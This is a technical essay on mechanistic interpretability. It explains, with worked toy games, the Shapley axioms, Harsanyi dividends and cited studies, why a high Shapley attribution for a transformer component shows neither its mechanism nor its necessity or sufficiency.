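# Why a high Shapley attribution does not identify a circuit mechanism

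## Scores, circuits and the inference between them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its output, through its internal parts and the signals between them. A large language model has many parts, so researchers need a way to decide which ones matter for a given behaviour. One way comes from game theory, where in 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Each member receives what they add to the team, averaged over every order in which the members could have joined. In a neural network, the parts are treated as the members and the network's performance as the winnings, and a part's share is called its Shapley value.

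A high Shapley value means that performance changes, on average, when researchers switch the part off. The value alone does not establish the part's mechanism, such as whether it finds a name or handles arithmetic. Understanding why requires some knowledge of what the parts are, what switching one off involves, and how the value is calculated.

### Components and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each one. Every layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling, its value after layer ℓ is

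h(ℓ) = h(0) + Attn(1) + MLP(1) + … + Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ),

where h(0) encodes the token itself and each later term is the output of one block. After the last layer, the network converts the sum into a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most probable next one.

A component is any part of the network that researchers can switch off or alter separately. In a transformer, the Attn terms come from attention heads, which move information between token positions. A head computes a "query" for the current position and a "key" for each position it can draw on, and how well they match determines each position's attention weight. The head then takes a weighted sum of "values", vectors computed at those positions, and adds it to the residual stream. Which positions a head draws on is therefore separate from what it copies, as Elhage and colleagues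 stress. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and their outputs add up.

The MLP terms come from multi-layer perceptrons, blocks that work on one position at a time. Each block multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each number between the two multiplications is a neuron. In image-recognition networks, the comparable unit is a filter, a small pattern detector that the network applies across the image.

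Some models replace the single MLP block in each layer with several, called experts. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with eight experts in every layer. A small router network picks two of them for each token, and the layer adds their weighted outputs. Despite the name, an expert need not specialise in a subject. When Jiang and colleagues compared the experts picked for biology abstracts, philosophy papers and scientific papers written in LaTeX, they saw no obvious pattern by topic.

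Outputs add up in the residual stream, but their effects on the final answer do not. A head in layer 3 contributes directly to the final sum and also changes the input to all later layers, so its effect on the answer depends on which later components are working.

### Ablation and the output metric

Ablation means replacing a component's output with an uninformative value. The crudest choice is zero, but Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a kind of constant. They instead used the mean over a reference set of inputs, which removes only what varies across that set. A third option is to insert the component's output from a different input.

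Researchers also have to choose an output metric, such as accuracy over a test set, accuracy on one class of image, or the logit difference (the logit of the right answer minus that of a particular wrong one). Each choice can change the result. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make this dependence on measurement the condition for every other inference about mechanisms. A component's Shapley value is likewise defined only for a given metric, ablation and set of inputs.

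### A coalition game with three components

Once researchers have fixed the metric and the ablation, they can ablate any combination of components and record the metric. The results for all combinations define a coalition game, in which v(S) is the value of the metric when the components in S are intact and all others are ablated. Before this idea was used on transformers, *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* treated biological experiments that disable several genes or neurons at once as the same kind of game.

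Take a toy network with two attention heads, A and B, and a neuron, C, in a later layer. The metric is the logit difference. Head A adds 2 to it. Head B adds 1, and also places a signal in the residual stream that C takes as input. With the signal present, C adds 4; without it, C adds nothing. Ablation sets a component's output to zero. There are eight possible sets:

| Intact components S | v(S) | Source of the number |
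|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | no component contributes |
| A | 2 | A |
| B | 1 | B's direct contribution |
| C | 0 | C receives no signal |
| A, B | 3 | 2 + 1 |
| A, C | 2 | A only, since C receives no signal |
| B, C | 5 | 1 + 4 |
| A, B, C | 7 | 2 + 1 + 4 |

The marginal contribution of a component i to a set S is v(S with i) − v(S). Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, define the Shapley value as the average of i's marginal contributions over all orders in which the players can join. For neuron C the six orders give:

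| Order of joining | C's marginal contribution |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 7 − 3 = 4 |
| B, A, C | 7 − 3 = 4 |
| B, C, A | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| A, C, B | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| C, A, B | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The total is 12, so C's Shapley value is 12/6 = 2. Several orders can put the same set in front of C, so one can also sum over sets and weight each by how often it occurs. With n components, and s for the number of components in S, the formula is

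φ(i) = Σ s!(n − s − 1)!/n! × (v(S with i) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. For C the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 each for A alone and B alone, and 1/3 for A and B together. This gives 0 + 0 + 4/6 + 4/3 = 2 again.

The same calculation gives A a value of 2 and B a value of 3. The three values add up to 7, the performance of the whole network, as one of the method's axioms requires. B's value consists of the 1 it adds on its own plus half of the 4 that B and C produce only together. That 4 is an interaction, the difference between a joint effect and the sum of the separate effects. A and C both score 2, although A adds 2 to every set it joins, while C adds 4 if the set contains B and nothing otherwise.

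*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses a game this small inside a single attention head, with the query, key and value channels as the three players. Each channel carries activations from either the original prompt or a contrasting one, and the calculation requires all eight combinations. Exact calculation soon becomes impractical for larger games, because n components have 2ⁿ possible sets. The language model GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and therefore more than 10⁴³ sets of heads. In such cases, researchers estimate Shapley values by averaging each component's marginal contributions over randomly sampled orders.

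### Who computes these scores

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) is the best-known use of Shapley values to score the components of large image-recognition networks. It scores filters by ablating them to their mean output, to find the few that matter most for accuracy, biased predictions or vulnerability to doctored images. Researchers can then inspect these filters, or remove the harmful ones without retraining the network.

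In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) extended the approach and called it multi-perturbation Shapley analysis. Their players include neurons, filters and the experts of a large language model, and their metric can have many values. For a network that generates faces, they computed each filter's contribution to every pixel. They present the method as a tool for interpreting, editing and compressing networks.

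Compression requires the least from the score. *SHAPE* (2026) describes a way to choose which experts to prune from a mixture-of-experts model. It computes a "Shapley-style" score from counts of how often the router activates experts together, without any ablation, and does not try to recover the exact Shapley value. An engineer who wants a smaller model can use this ranking and test the pruned model afterwards without knowing what the discarded experts were computing, but interpretation requires that knowledge.

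### Circuits and mechanism claims

A neural network is a graph whose nodes are its components, with an edge from one node to another wherever the first node's output feeds into the second. A circuit is a subgraph that researchers hold responsible for a particular behaviour. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes the usual test, which is to ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour survives. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. It is a property of the whole circuit, so a circuit can pass the test even if no one knows what each node in it does.

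A mechanism is more than a set of parts. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) adopts a definition from the philosophers of science William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, in which a mechanism performs its function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the organisation of a model's activations, or of the transformations applied to them, that together produce a behaviour. A list of Shapley values ranks the parts but leaves out their operations and organisation.

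A mechanism claim is a claim that a component carries a stated variable or performs a stated operation in the algorithm behind a behaviour. It concerns the component's causal role, meaning what it receives, computes and passes on. Hu and colleagues distinguish this from causal relevance. Ablating a component can show that it is relevant, because changing it affects the behaviour, but the same effect may fit several accounts of what the component does.

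The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small shows what a full mechanism claim looks like. Their task is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A simple algorithm suffices: find all the names so far, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues assign 26 attention heads to seven groups, each with its own part in carrying this out:

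- Previous token heads copy information about the first "John" to the position just after it, at "went".
- Duplicate token heads work at the second "John". They attend to the first one and record its position, which marks the name as a repeat.
- Induction heads supply the same signal by another route: at the second "John" they attend to "went", which the previous token heads have marked as following "John".
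- S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it changes the queries of the name mover heads and steers their attention away from "John".
- Name mover heads, working at the end of the sentence, attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.
- Negative name mover heads do the reverse and lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges against confident mistakes.
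- Backup name mover heads normally do not move "Mary" to the output, but take over the job when researchers ablate the name mover heads.

Each entry specifies an operation, and most specify where its input comes from or where its result goes, so the account can be tested. If the S-inhibition heads work as described, disrupting their signal should shift the name movers' attention back towards "John". Wang and colleagues observed this shift when they ran the experiment. They also checked that the name mover heads generally copy whichever name they attend to. The evidence is weaker for other components. For lack of time, they left out some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads, and they took only a preliminary look at the MLP blocks. The model could not do the task with every MLP block after the first layer ablated, but they left it to later work to determine what those blocks contribute.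 They identified the roles in the circuit by tracing signals backwards from the output, one connection at a time, and by designing experiments around each proposed function, rather than by computing Shapley values.

### From a score to a mechanism

The route from a Shapley value to a claim of this kind has four stages:

1. The component has a high Shapley value for some behaviour.
2. So the output depends on the component.
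3. So the behaviour needs the component, or the component is enough to produce it.
4. So the component performs step X of the algorithm.

Researchers seldom state this argument in full, and it usually enters through their choice of words. Ghorbani and Zou subtitle their paper "Discovering the Responsible Neurons" and describe fewer than 30 filters as "crucially necessary" for good accuracy. Accuracy collapsed when they ablated the top filters together, which supports the phrase for the group but not for each filter in it. Dixit and colleagues promise an attribution of "function" in their title, then concede in their discussion that the method shows what each unit does and not how it does it. Even that overstates the result, since the method measures how much each unit contributes to a task.

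A positive Shapley value is usually good evidence that the metric depends on the component. The value is an average of the component's marginal contributions, so at least one of them must be at least as large as the average. The component therefore raises the metric for at least one set of intact components. This holds only for the chosen metric, ablation and inputs, and if the score is an estimate, the sampling error must be small enough to rule out zero. If the ablation sets the component's output to zero, the metric may also drop because later components malfunction on an input they never received in training, rather than because they lack useful information.

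The remaining claims in the argument do not follow from arithmetic alone, and each needs its own test. A component is necessary, given a stated condition of the other components, if the behaviour fails without it. When the other components are intact, the test compares two entries in the table, v(all) and v(all but i). A component is sufficient if it produces the behaviour when everything else is ablated, and the entry for that test is v(i alone). The Shapley value combines these entries with all the others.

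The claim about step X needs evidence beyond the table, because no entry records what a component received or passed on. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* illustrates Shapley values with an orchestra. The conductor would probably have a large value, because without a conductor the players could fall out of time and make many errors. A single violinist would probably have a small one, because the other strings cover the loss. Both scores are reasonable measures of contribution to the performance, but someone who relied on the highest score to find the source of the sound would choose the conductor, who plays no instrument.

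## What the Shapley axioms guarantee and what they leave open

Many formulas could divide a network's performance among its components. Researchers who choose the Shapley value usually cite a theorem that it is the only formula satisfying a short list of axioms. Ghorbani and Zou give this reason for applying it to neurons. The axioms concern the fair division of a total. Each has a definite meaning for a network, but none refers to a component's causal role.

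### The four axioms

Write N for the set of all n components, ∅ for the empty set and φ(i) for the score of component i. The axioms, which Rozemberczki and colleagues set out in nearly this form, are:

- Dummy (or null player): if v(S with i) = v(S) for every set S that does not contain i, then φ(i) = 0.
- Symmetry: if v(S with i) = v(S with j) for every set S that contains neither i nor j, then φ(i) = φ(j).
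- Efficiency: the scores of all n components add up to v(N) − v(∅).
- Additivity: for two games v and w with the same components, the score of i in the game v + w is its score in v plus its score in w.

Game theorists usually set v(∅) to zero, since a team without members earns nothing. But a network with every component ablated may still score above zero by chance, so the version of efficiency above subtracts v(∅). *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) does the same.

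The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms in every possible game. This uniqueness theorem goes back to Shapley's 1953 paper, which used three axioms, listed in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) warns that the original theorem does not automatically cover every modern restatement, but uniqueness does hold for the four axioms above.

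### What each axiom means for a network

A component is a dummy if ablating it never changes the metric, whichever other components are intact. Ghorbani and Zou's example is a neuron whose parameters are all zero. A working component can also be a dummy, because this definition depends on the metric. Suppose a head detects questions and shifts the logits of "Mary" and "John" by the same amount. It never changes the difference between those logits, so its Shapley value is zero when that difference is the metric.

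The symmetry axiom gives equal scores to components that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition containing neither of them, but such components can have different functions. For example, one head might find the position of a name, and a later head might copy the name from that position. If neither head affects the metric without the other, they are symmetric and must receive the same score. Equal scores are weaker evidence of a shared function than symmetry is, because components can have equal scores without being symmetric, as A and C did in the previous section's toy network.

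Efficiency follows from arithmetic alone. In any order of joining, the components move the metric step by step from v(∅) to v(N), so the steps add up to v(N) − v(∅). Each component's Shapley value is its average step across all orders, so the values have the same sum. This would be true even if v were a table of random numbers. Researchers may therefore have scores for a model's heads that add up to its full logit difference and still know nothing about how the heads produce it. A head's having 30% of the total also doesn't mean that it carries out 30% of the algorithm.

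Additivity lets researchers combine scores from different inputs. If the metric for a dataset is the average over its prompts, a component's score for the dataset is the average of its scores on the prompts. Ghorbani and Zou suggest that hospitals that cannot share patient data could each score a model's neurons locally and then pool the results. The pooled score does not establish that a component does the same thing on every input. A head that adds 2 to the metric on half the prompts and nothing on the rest scores 1, the same as a head that adds 1 on every prompt.

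Adding games together can also spoil a Shapley ranking. Li and colleagues judge a ranking by adding the players one at a time, highest-ranked first, and summing the value of the game after each addition. They found two four-player games in which the Shapley ranking gives the highest possible sum, but in the combined game it gives the lowest. They found this example immediately by random search and report that many others exist.

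### Two components, four games

With two components there are only two orders of joining, so the formula for component 1 is

φ(1) = ½ [v(1) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(12) − v(2)],

where v(12) is the metric with both components intact. The table applies it to four games, all with v(∅) = 0.

| Game | v(1) | v(2) | v(12) | φ(1) | φ(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Either suffices | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
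| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Cancelling | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The additive game could come from two heads that each write half of the answer's logit to the residual stream. In the either-suffices game, each head might write enough to drive a later neuron to its maximum, so adding the other head's output changes nothing. In the both-needed game, one head might send a signal that the other requires. A researcher who had only the scores could not tell these three circuits apart. If v(1) and v(2) both equal some number x and v(12) = 1, each score is ½x + ½(1 − x), which is ½ for every x.

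The dummy axiom gives every dummy a score of zero, but a component that scores zero need not be a dummy, as the cancelling game shows. Suppose that two heads each write the right answer, and that a later neuron suppresses the answer when both heads write it. Adding either head raises the metric from 0 to 1 when the other is absent and lowers it from 1 to 0 when the other is present. These changes average to zero, so each head scores zero even though adding it always changes the metric.

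Ghorbani and Zou describe the mirror image of this game when they explain the strengths of their method. Two neurons improve performance if both are present or both are absent, and harm it if only one is present. They point out that the Shapley formula considers all these settings. But if performance is the same with both neurons as with neither, each neuron's score is zero.

Input features can have the same problem. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs functions in which a feature relevant to a prediction has a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant feature has a nonzero value. These values are computed exactly, so better sampling would not help.

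### Interactions as dividends

The economist John Harsanyi found a way to write any game that separates these cases. He assigned every group of players a dividend, the part of the group's value that no smaller group within it accounts for. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, use dividends to measure interactions in neural networks. The dividend of a group S is

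d(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T),

where the sum runs over every set T inside S, including S itself, and |S| is the number of members of S. With v(∅) = 0, a single component's dividend is v(1), and a pair's dividend is v(12) − v(1) − v(2). Adding up the dividends of all the groups inside a set gives back the value of that set, so no information is lost.

The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of its group:

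φ(i) = Σ d(S)/|S|, summed over every group S that contains i.

For the four games this gives:

| Game | d(1) | d(2) | d(12) | Score of each component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ + 0 = ½ |
| Either suffices | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 − ½ = ½ |
| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 + ½ = ½ |
| Cancelling | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

A negative dividend means that the components overlap or interfere, and a positive one means that together they produce something they cannot produce separately. The toy network in the previous section has only three nonzero dividends: 2 for A, 1 for B, and 4 for B and C together.

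Dividends also explain why the Shapley value is unique. In a unanimity game, the metric is 1 when every member of some group G is intact and 0 otherwise. Components outside G are dummies, so they score zero. The members of G are symmetric, so they score the same, and by efficiency their scores add up to 1. Each member therefore scores 1/|G|. *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) notes that every game can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of unanimity games. The weights are the dividends, so additivity fixes the scores for every game.

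The equal split therefore follows from the symmetry axiom, without any need to examine the components. In the toy network, the signal travels only from B to C, but the formula gives each half of the 4.

### From 2ⁿ − 1 numbers to n

In a game with n components and v(∅) = 0, v can take any value on each of the 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty subsets of components. The Shapley calculation reduces these values to n scores, so 1,023 values become ten scores for a network with ten components.

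Kleinberg and Weiss (1985), in *Equivalent N-Person Games and the Null Space of the Shapley Value*, studied which games have the same scores. Two games do exactly when every player scores zero in the game given by their difference. These zero-score games form the null space, which has 2ⁿ − 1 − n dimensions, or 1,013 for ten components. For two components, it has one dimension and consists of the multiples of the cancelling game. Adding half of the cancelling game to the additive game gives the either-suffices game, and subtracting half gives the both-needed game.

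Averaging the marginal contributions differently recovers only part of the missing information if the weights depend only on the size of the set of other components. These averages, called semivalues, include the Banzhaf value, which gives every set the same weight. *What Semivalues Cannot See* (Fried, 2026) shows that computing every semivalue for every component reveals only each component's total dividend from groups of each size. These totals come to n² − n + 1 numbers. For ten components that is 91 numbers, compared with 1,023 individual dividends.

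With three components or fewer, the totals are enough to reconstruct the game. With four, they may not be, and a small example built from Fried's proof shows why this matters for circuits. In the first network, head A sends a signal that B needs, and C sends a signal that D needs. In the second, A's signal goes to C and B's goes to D. Each working pair adds 1 to the metric, and a head does nothing without its partner. Every head has a Shapley value of ½ in both networks, and every other semivalue also gives the same results for both. The networks differ only in their connections, which a circuit diagram has to get right. A single entry of the table would distinguish them, because with only A and B intact, the metric is 1 in the first network and 0 in the second.

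Scores for pairs and larger groups can supply information that the individual scores lack. Fried proves that a complete reconstruction of the game may require interactions among up to half of the players, which means groups of up to five for ten components. Researchers can also drop symmetry and split the dividends in unequal proportions. Each set of proportions still yields only n scores, but enough different sets would together determine the whole game.

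The size of this loss depends on the game. Fried measured the fraction of a game's squared length that semivalues can recover. The fraction was between 0.90 and 1.00 for several classic ten-player games from economics, such as sharing the cost of an airport runway. It was 0.59 for a game that needs four particular players, and 0.089 for random games. Fried expects component attribution to lie towards the low end, but measured only stylised games, not neural networks.

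Ren and colleagues offer some evidence that real networks are far from random. They treated the inputs of trained networks as players and found that fewer than 100 interactions were usually enough to approximate the output for every combination of masked inputs. But the scores can be insufficient even when there are few interactions, as in the two networks with heads A to D, which have only two each.

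### Uniqueness as an argument for the score

The uniqueness theorem is conditional: anyone who wants a rule that satisfies all four axioms must use the Shapley value. It does not establish that a good account of a network has to satisfy them. If researchers give up any one axiom, other rules become available:

| Axiom dropped | A rule that satisfies the other three |
|---|---|
| Dummy | Equal shares: every component receives (v(N) − v(∅))/n |
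| Symmetry | Weighted Shapley values, which split dividends in fixed unequal proportions |
| Efficiency | The Banzhaf value |
| Additivity | The egalitarian least core, which finds scores by solving an optimisation problem |

Li and colleagues cite experiments in which semivalues that violate efficiency often did better than the Shapley value in downstream tasks. They add that when only the ranking matters, there is little reason to require the scores to have a particular sum.

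Additivity has attracted the most criticism. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) quote a game theory textbook's description of it as "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the other axioms. They argue that the sum of two games has no particularly clear meaning. Ghorbani and Zou's work provides a fair reply for networks, since performance on two test sets together is a natural sum of two games. But this reply covers only metrics that add up in this way. For instance, a model's worst accuracy across several groups of people is not a sum of separate measurements on each group.

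A more general reply comes from a 1985 result by the game theorist Peyton Young, which Hart (1990) describes in *Advances in Value Theory*. Young replaced both additivity and the dummy axiom with the single requirement that a player's value depend only on that player's marginal contributions. Together with efficiency and symmetry, this requirement again leaves only the Shapley value, so additivity follows. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) relies on a related version, in which a player whose marginal contributions are at least as large in one game as in another must have at least as high a value in the first game.

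Young's result answers the complaint that additivity is arbitrary, but it weakens the case for inferring a mechanism from a score, because it requires a component to keep the same score if its marginal contributions stay the same, even if a completely different computation now produces them. This suits Shapley's purpose. His 1953 paper, *A value for n-person games*, starts from the need to value the prospect of having to play a game. Hart likewise describes the Shapley value as a player's expected payoff, assessed in advance. Someone deciding whether to join a game needs to know what it is worth to them, but doesn't need to know how the other players produce the winnings.

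### Whether the score accounts for interactions

For Ghorbani and Zou, the formula's most important property is that it "takes into account the interactions between neurons". The online post *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought* makes a similar claim about the numbers GPT-4 writes down while reasoning through a problem. Its author wanted to know which earlier numbers each new number depends on. Blanking out one number at a time can miss a dependence. If the model takes a vote among three earlier numbers, for example, losing one vote may change very little. The author writes that the Shapley value would give each of the three a third of the credit.

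This is an advantage over ablating components one at a time, because all three numbers receive a positive score. But each would also score a third if any one of them were enough, if all three were needed, or if each added a third. If two votes out of three decide the result, the dividends are 0 for each number alone, 1 for each pair and −2 for all three together, so each number scores ½ + ½ − ⅔ = ⅓. The calculation includes the interactions, but they can't be recovered from the scores. The post acknowledges that the scores may not match the flow of information inside the model.

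The average therefore does account for interactions, but describing it that way is misleading because researchers can't tell from it whether two components cooperate, overlap or interfere. To find out, they have to look at d(12) or the entries used to compute it.

### Objections to Shapley-based explanation

Kumar and colleagues criticize Shapley scores for input features, such as a person's income in a model that approves loans. Several of their points also apply to scores for a model's components.

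Suppose a model computes f(x) = x₁x₂, where the two features are independent and each averages zero. If either feature is unknown, the expected output is zero, so each receives half of the output. With x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0.1, both score ½. With d such features multiplied together, each receives f(x)/d, however large or small its own value. In a linear model, each feature's score is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which matches most people's idea of importance. The equal split for a product is a reasonable division of credit, because no feature changes the expected output without the others, but it doesn't show that the model multiplies.

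Kumar and colleagues also question the averaging itself. Each marginal contribution is a separate comparison between the model's performance with S and i and its performance with S alone. People who ask for an explanation usually have one such comparison in mind. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a beetle whose wings grow long at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. If the metric is 1 for long wings and 0 otherwise, the temperature scores ⅔ and each mutation scores ⅙. The temperature rightly ranks first, but a reader could not tell from the scores that it is necessary for long wings, or that one mutation can replace the other.

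In the same example, the scores depend on which players are included. If the beetle has only one of the mutations, the temperature and that mutation score ½ each. Adding the spare mutation raises the temperature's score to ⅔, although its role in wing growth has not changed. Kumar and colleagues prove a similar result for a dataset in which one feature is an exact copy of another. A network may contain near-copies of a component, and researchers must also decide whether to count a head as one player or treat its parts separately.

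A positive Shapley value also does not mean that increasing an input would raise the output. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with one input, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², whose average output is zero. A person with x = 1 has an output of 2 and a Shapley value of 2, but any increase in x lowers the output. For a network, the game compares an intact component with an ablated one and does not include an amplified one, so a high score does not show that strengthening a head would improve the metric.

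Researchers disagree about whether an input feature that the model ignores deserves credit when it is correlated with one that the model uses. This dispute largely disappears for components, because researchers can intervene on them directly. One difficulty from the dispute remains, since an intervention such as ablation to zero can put the model into a state that never occurred in training.

Ren and colleagues treat this as a problem to solve and give a small example of how serious it can be. A function multiplies (x₁ − 2) by (x₂ − 3), and the inputs are 3 and 4, so the output is 1. If "absent" means setting x₁ to 2 or x₂ to 3, removing either input brings the output to zero. The only nonzero dividend is 1, for the pair, so each input scores ½. If "absent" means setting an input to 1 instead, the dividends are −4 for x₁, −3 for x₂ and 6 for the pair, and the scores become −1 and 0. The function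 and the inputs are the same, and both sets of scores satisfy all four axioms.

To avoid such results, Ren and colleagues trained replacement values to remove a network's existing interactions without creating new ones. On a standard set of small photographs, the ratio of leftover and newly created interactions to the original ones was 0.80 when they replaced pixels with their average values and 0.12 when they used the trained replacements. Better replacements make the dividends more trustworthy. Researchers can then study the dividends directly, before the Shapley formula divides them up.

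## Why a high score shows neither necessity nor sufficiency

A Shapley value averages a component's effect over many conditions of the rest of the network. The claim that a behaviour needs the component concerns only one condition, as does the claim that the component is enough to produce the behaviour. A high average therefore cannot settle either claim, even if researchers have chosen the ablation well and computed the value exactly.

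### One component, many conditions

Suppose the metric v is 1 when a network shows a behaviour and 0 when it does not. The behaviour occurs with every component intact and disappears with every component ablated. Component i passes the earlier test of necessity, which leaves the other components intact, if v(all but i) = 0. It passes the test of sufficiency, which ablates the others, if v(i alone) = 1.

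Suppose some of the other components, the set S, are intact and the rest are ablated. If v(S) = 0 and v(S with i) = 1, then ablating i stops the behaviour and restoring i brings it back, so i is both necessary and sufficient in that condition. A claim that a component is necessary or sufficient is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which other components are intact.

A set of components K is likewise necessary if v(all but K) = 0 and sufficient if v(K) = 1. K is sufficient exactly when the set of all remaining components is not necessary, because both conditions depend on the same table entry, v(K).

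If adding a component never stops the behaviour, exactly one component in each order of joining switches the metric from 0 to 1. Component i's Shapley value is then the fraction of orders in which i makes the switch. It joins first in 1/n of the orders, which tests ordinary sufficiency, and last in another 1/n, which tests ordinary necessity. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, these two tests therefore have a weight of 1/144 each. The other 142/144 falls on conditions where some of the other heads are present and some are absent.

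Published tests differ in their conditions and in how large an effect they require. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) counts a set of heads as necessary if ablating it lowers performance. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a study of subject-verb agreement, requires the preference for the right verb form to fall almost to zero. Its test of sufficiency also leaves the rest of the network intact. Researchers swap a component's activations between a sentence with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, then check whether the predicted verb changes to match.

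Another version uses amplification. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) selected eight filters associated with an image class and multiplied their activations by 30 to 70. The network switched to that class in 76.3% of trials, compared with 6.7% for random filters. The filters can therefore drive the output when amplified, but the test does not show that they could produce it alone at normal strength. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy to 61.7% on images the network had classified correctly, so they matter, but the network still classified most of those images correctly without them.

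### Four heads and a threshold

Four attention heads write to the residual stream in the same direction. Head A writes 2 units, heads B, C and D write 1 unit each, and a later neuron fires if the total is at least 3. The metric is 1 if the neuron fires and 0 otherwise, and ablation sets a head's output to zero.

Head A makes the neuron fire if the heads that joined before it have written 1 or 2 units, which happens when A joins second or third. If A joins first, the total reaches only 2, and if it joins last, the neuron is already firing. A takes each of the four places equally often, so its score is 1/2. By efficiency and symmetry, the other three heads score 1/6 each.

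A therefore scores three times as much as any other head. But the neuron doesn't need A, because B, C and D together write 3 units, which is enough. A alone is not enough, because it writes only 2. A differs from the other heads only in writing the same signal at twice the strength.

The score also depends on counting A as one component. If two heads wrote 1 unit each in its place, there would be five identical heads, each scoring 1/5, and those two would total 2/5 rather than A's 1/2.

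Changing the neuron's threshold changes whether A is necessary or sufficient, but not its score:

| Threshold | A alone (2 units) | B, C and D (3 units) | Head A is | Scores of A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | fires | fires | sufficient but not necessary | 1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 |
| 3 | does not fire | fires | neither | 1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 |
| 4 | does not fire | does not fire | necessary but not sufficient | 1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 |

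The match between thresholds 2 and 4 follows from a theorem in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024). Every component has the same Shapley value in two games: one where a set earns 1 if it produces the behaviour by itself, and one where a set earns 1 if ablating it stops the behaviour. This is because reversing an order of joining gives an order of ablation in which the same component makes the difference. In the four-head network, the sets that make the neuron fire at threshold 2 are exactly the sets whose ablation silences it at threshold 4. The Shapley value therefore cannot distinguish a sufficient component from a necessary one.

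Testing one component at a time has a different weakness, in that it can miss relevant components. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) compares two tests that use a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which does not. "Noising" puts a component's corrupted activation into the clean run to test necessity. "Denoising" puts its clean activation into the corrupted run to test sufficiency. If a behaviour requires both of two components, noising finds both and denoising finds neither. If either component is enough, the results are reversed. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, 2025) attributes incomplete circuits to cases of this second kind and combines noising and denoising to find them.

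At threshold 3, both tests would miss all four heads if researchers changed one head at a time. Ablating one head leaves the neuron firing, and restoring one head to a fully ablated network doesn't make it fire. The Shapley value correctly gives every head a positive score. A similar pattern occurs in real networks. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports results for all 1,024 combinations of ten heads in GPT-2 small, where some heads had little effect individually but contributed substantially in pairs.

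### When necessity or sufficiency implies a top rank

The inference does work in the opposite direction in some games. Suppose that v is never negative and is 0 for every set that lacks i. Then no component outscores i. To prove this, take any other component j, subtract the formula for φ(j) from the one for φ(i), and collect the terms:

φ(i) − φ(j) = Σ s!(n − s − 2)!/(n − 1)! × (v(S with i) − v(S with j)),

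where the sum runs over every set S that contains neither i nor j. The set "S with j" lacks i, so its value is 0, while v(S with i) is at least 0. No term in the sum is negative, so φ(i) ≥ φ(j).

The same formula applies to sufficiency. If v never exceeds 1 and equals 1 for every set that contains i, then v(S with i) = 1 and v(S with j) is at most 1, so again no term is negative. In such games, a necessary or sufficient component always has the top score, possibly tied with others. But head A at threshold 3 has the top score and is neither necessary nor sufficient.

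The highest score can also be very small. If a behaviour needs all n components, each scores 1/n, which is about 0.007 for 144 heads. A researcher who discards every component below a fixed cut-off could then discard the whole mechanism.

The proof needs both bounds on v. Létoffé and colleagues give an example with two input features where the proof does not apply because v rises above 1. In it, v is 3/4 for the empty set, 1 for the first feature alone, 5/4 for the second alone and 1 for both. Fixing the first feature guarantees an output of 1, but that feature scores 0 because it adds 1/4 when it joins first and subtracts 1/4 when it joins second. The second feature scores 1/4.

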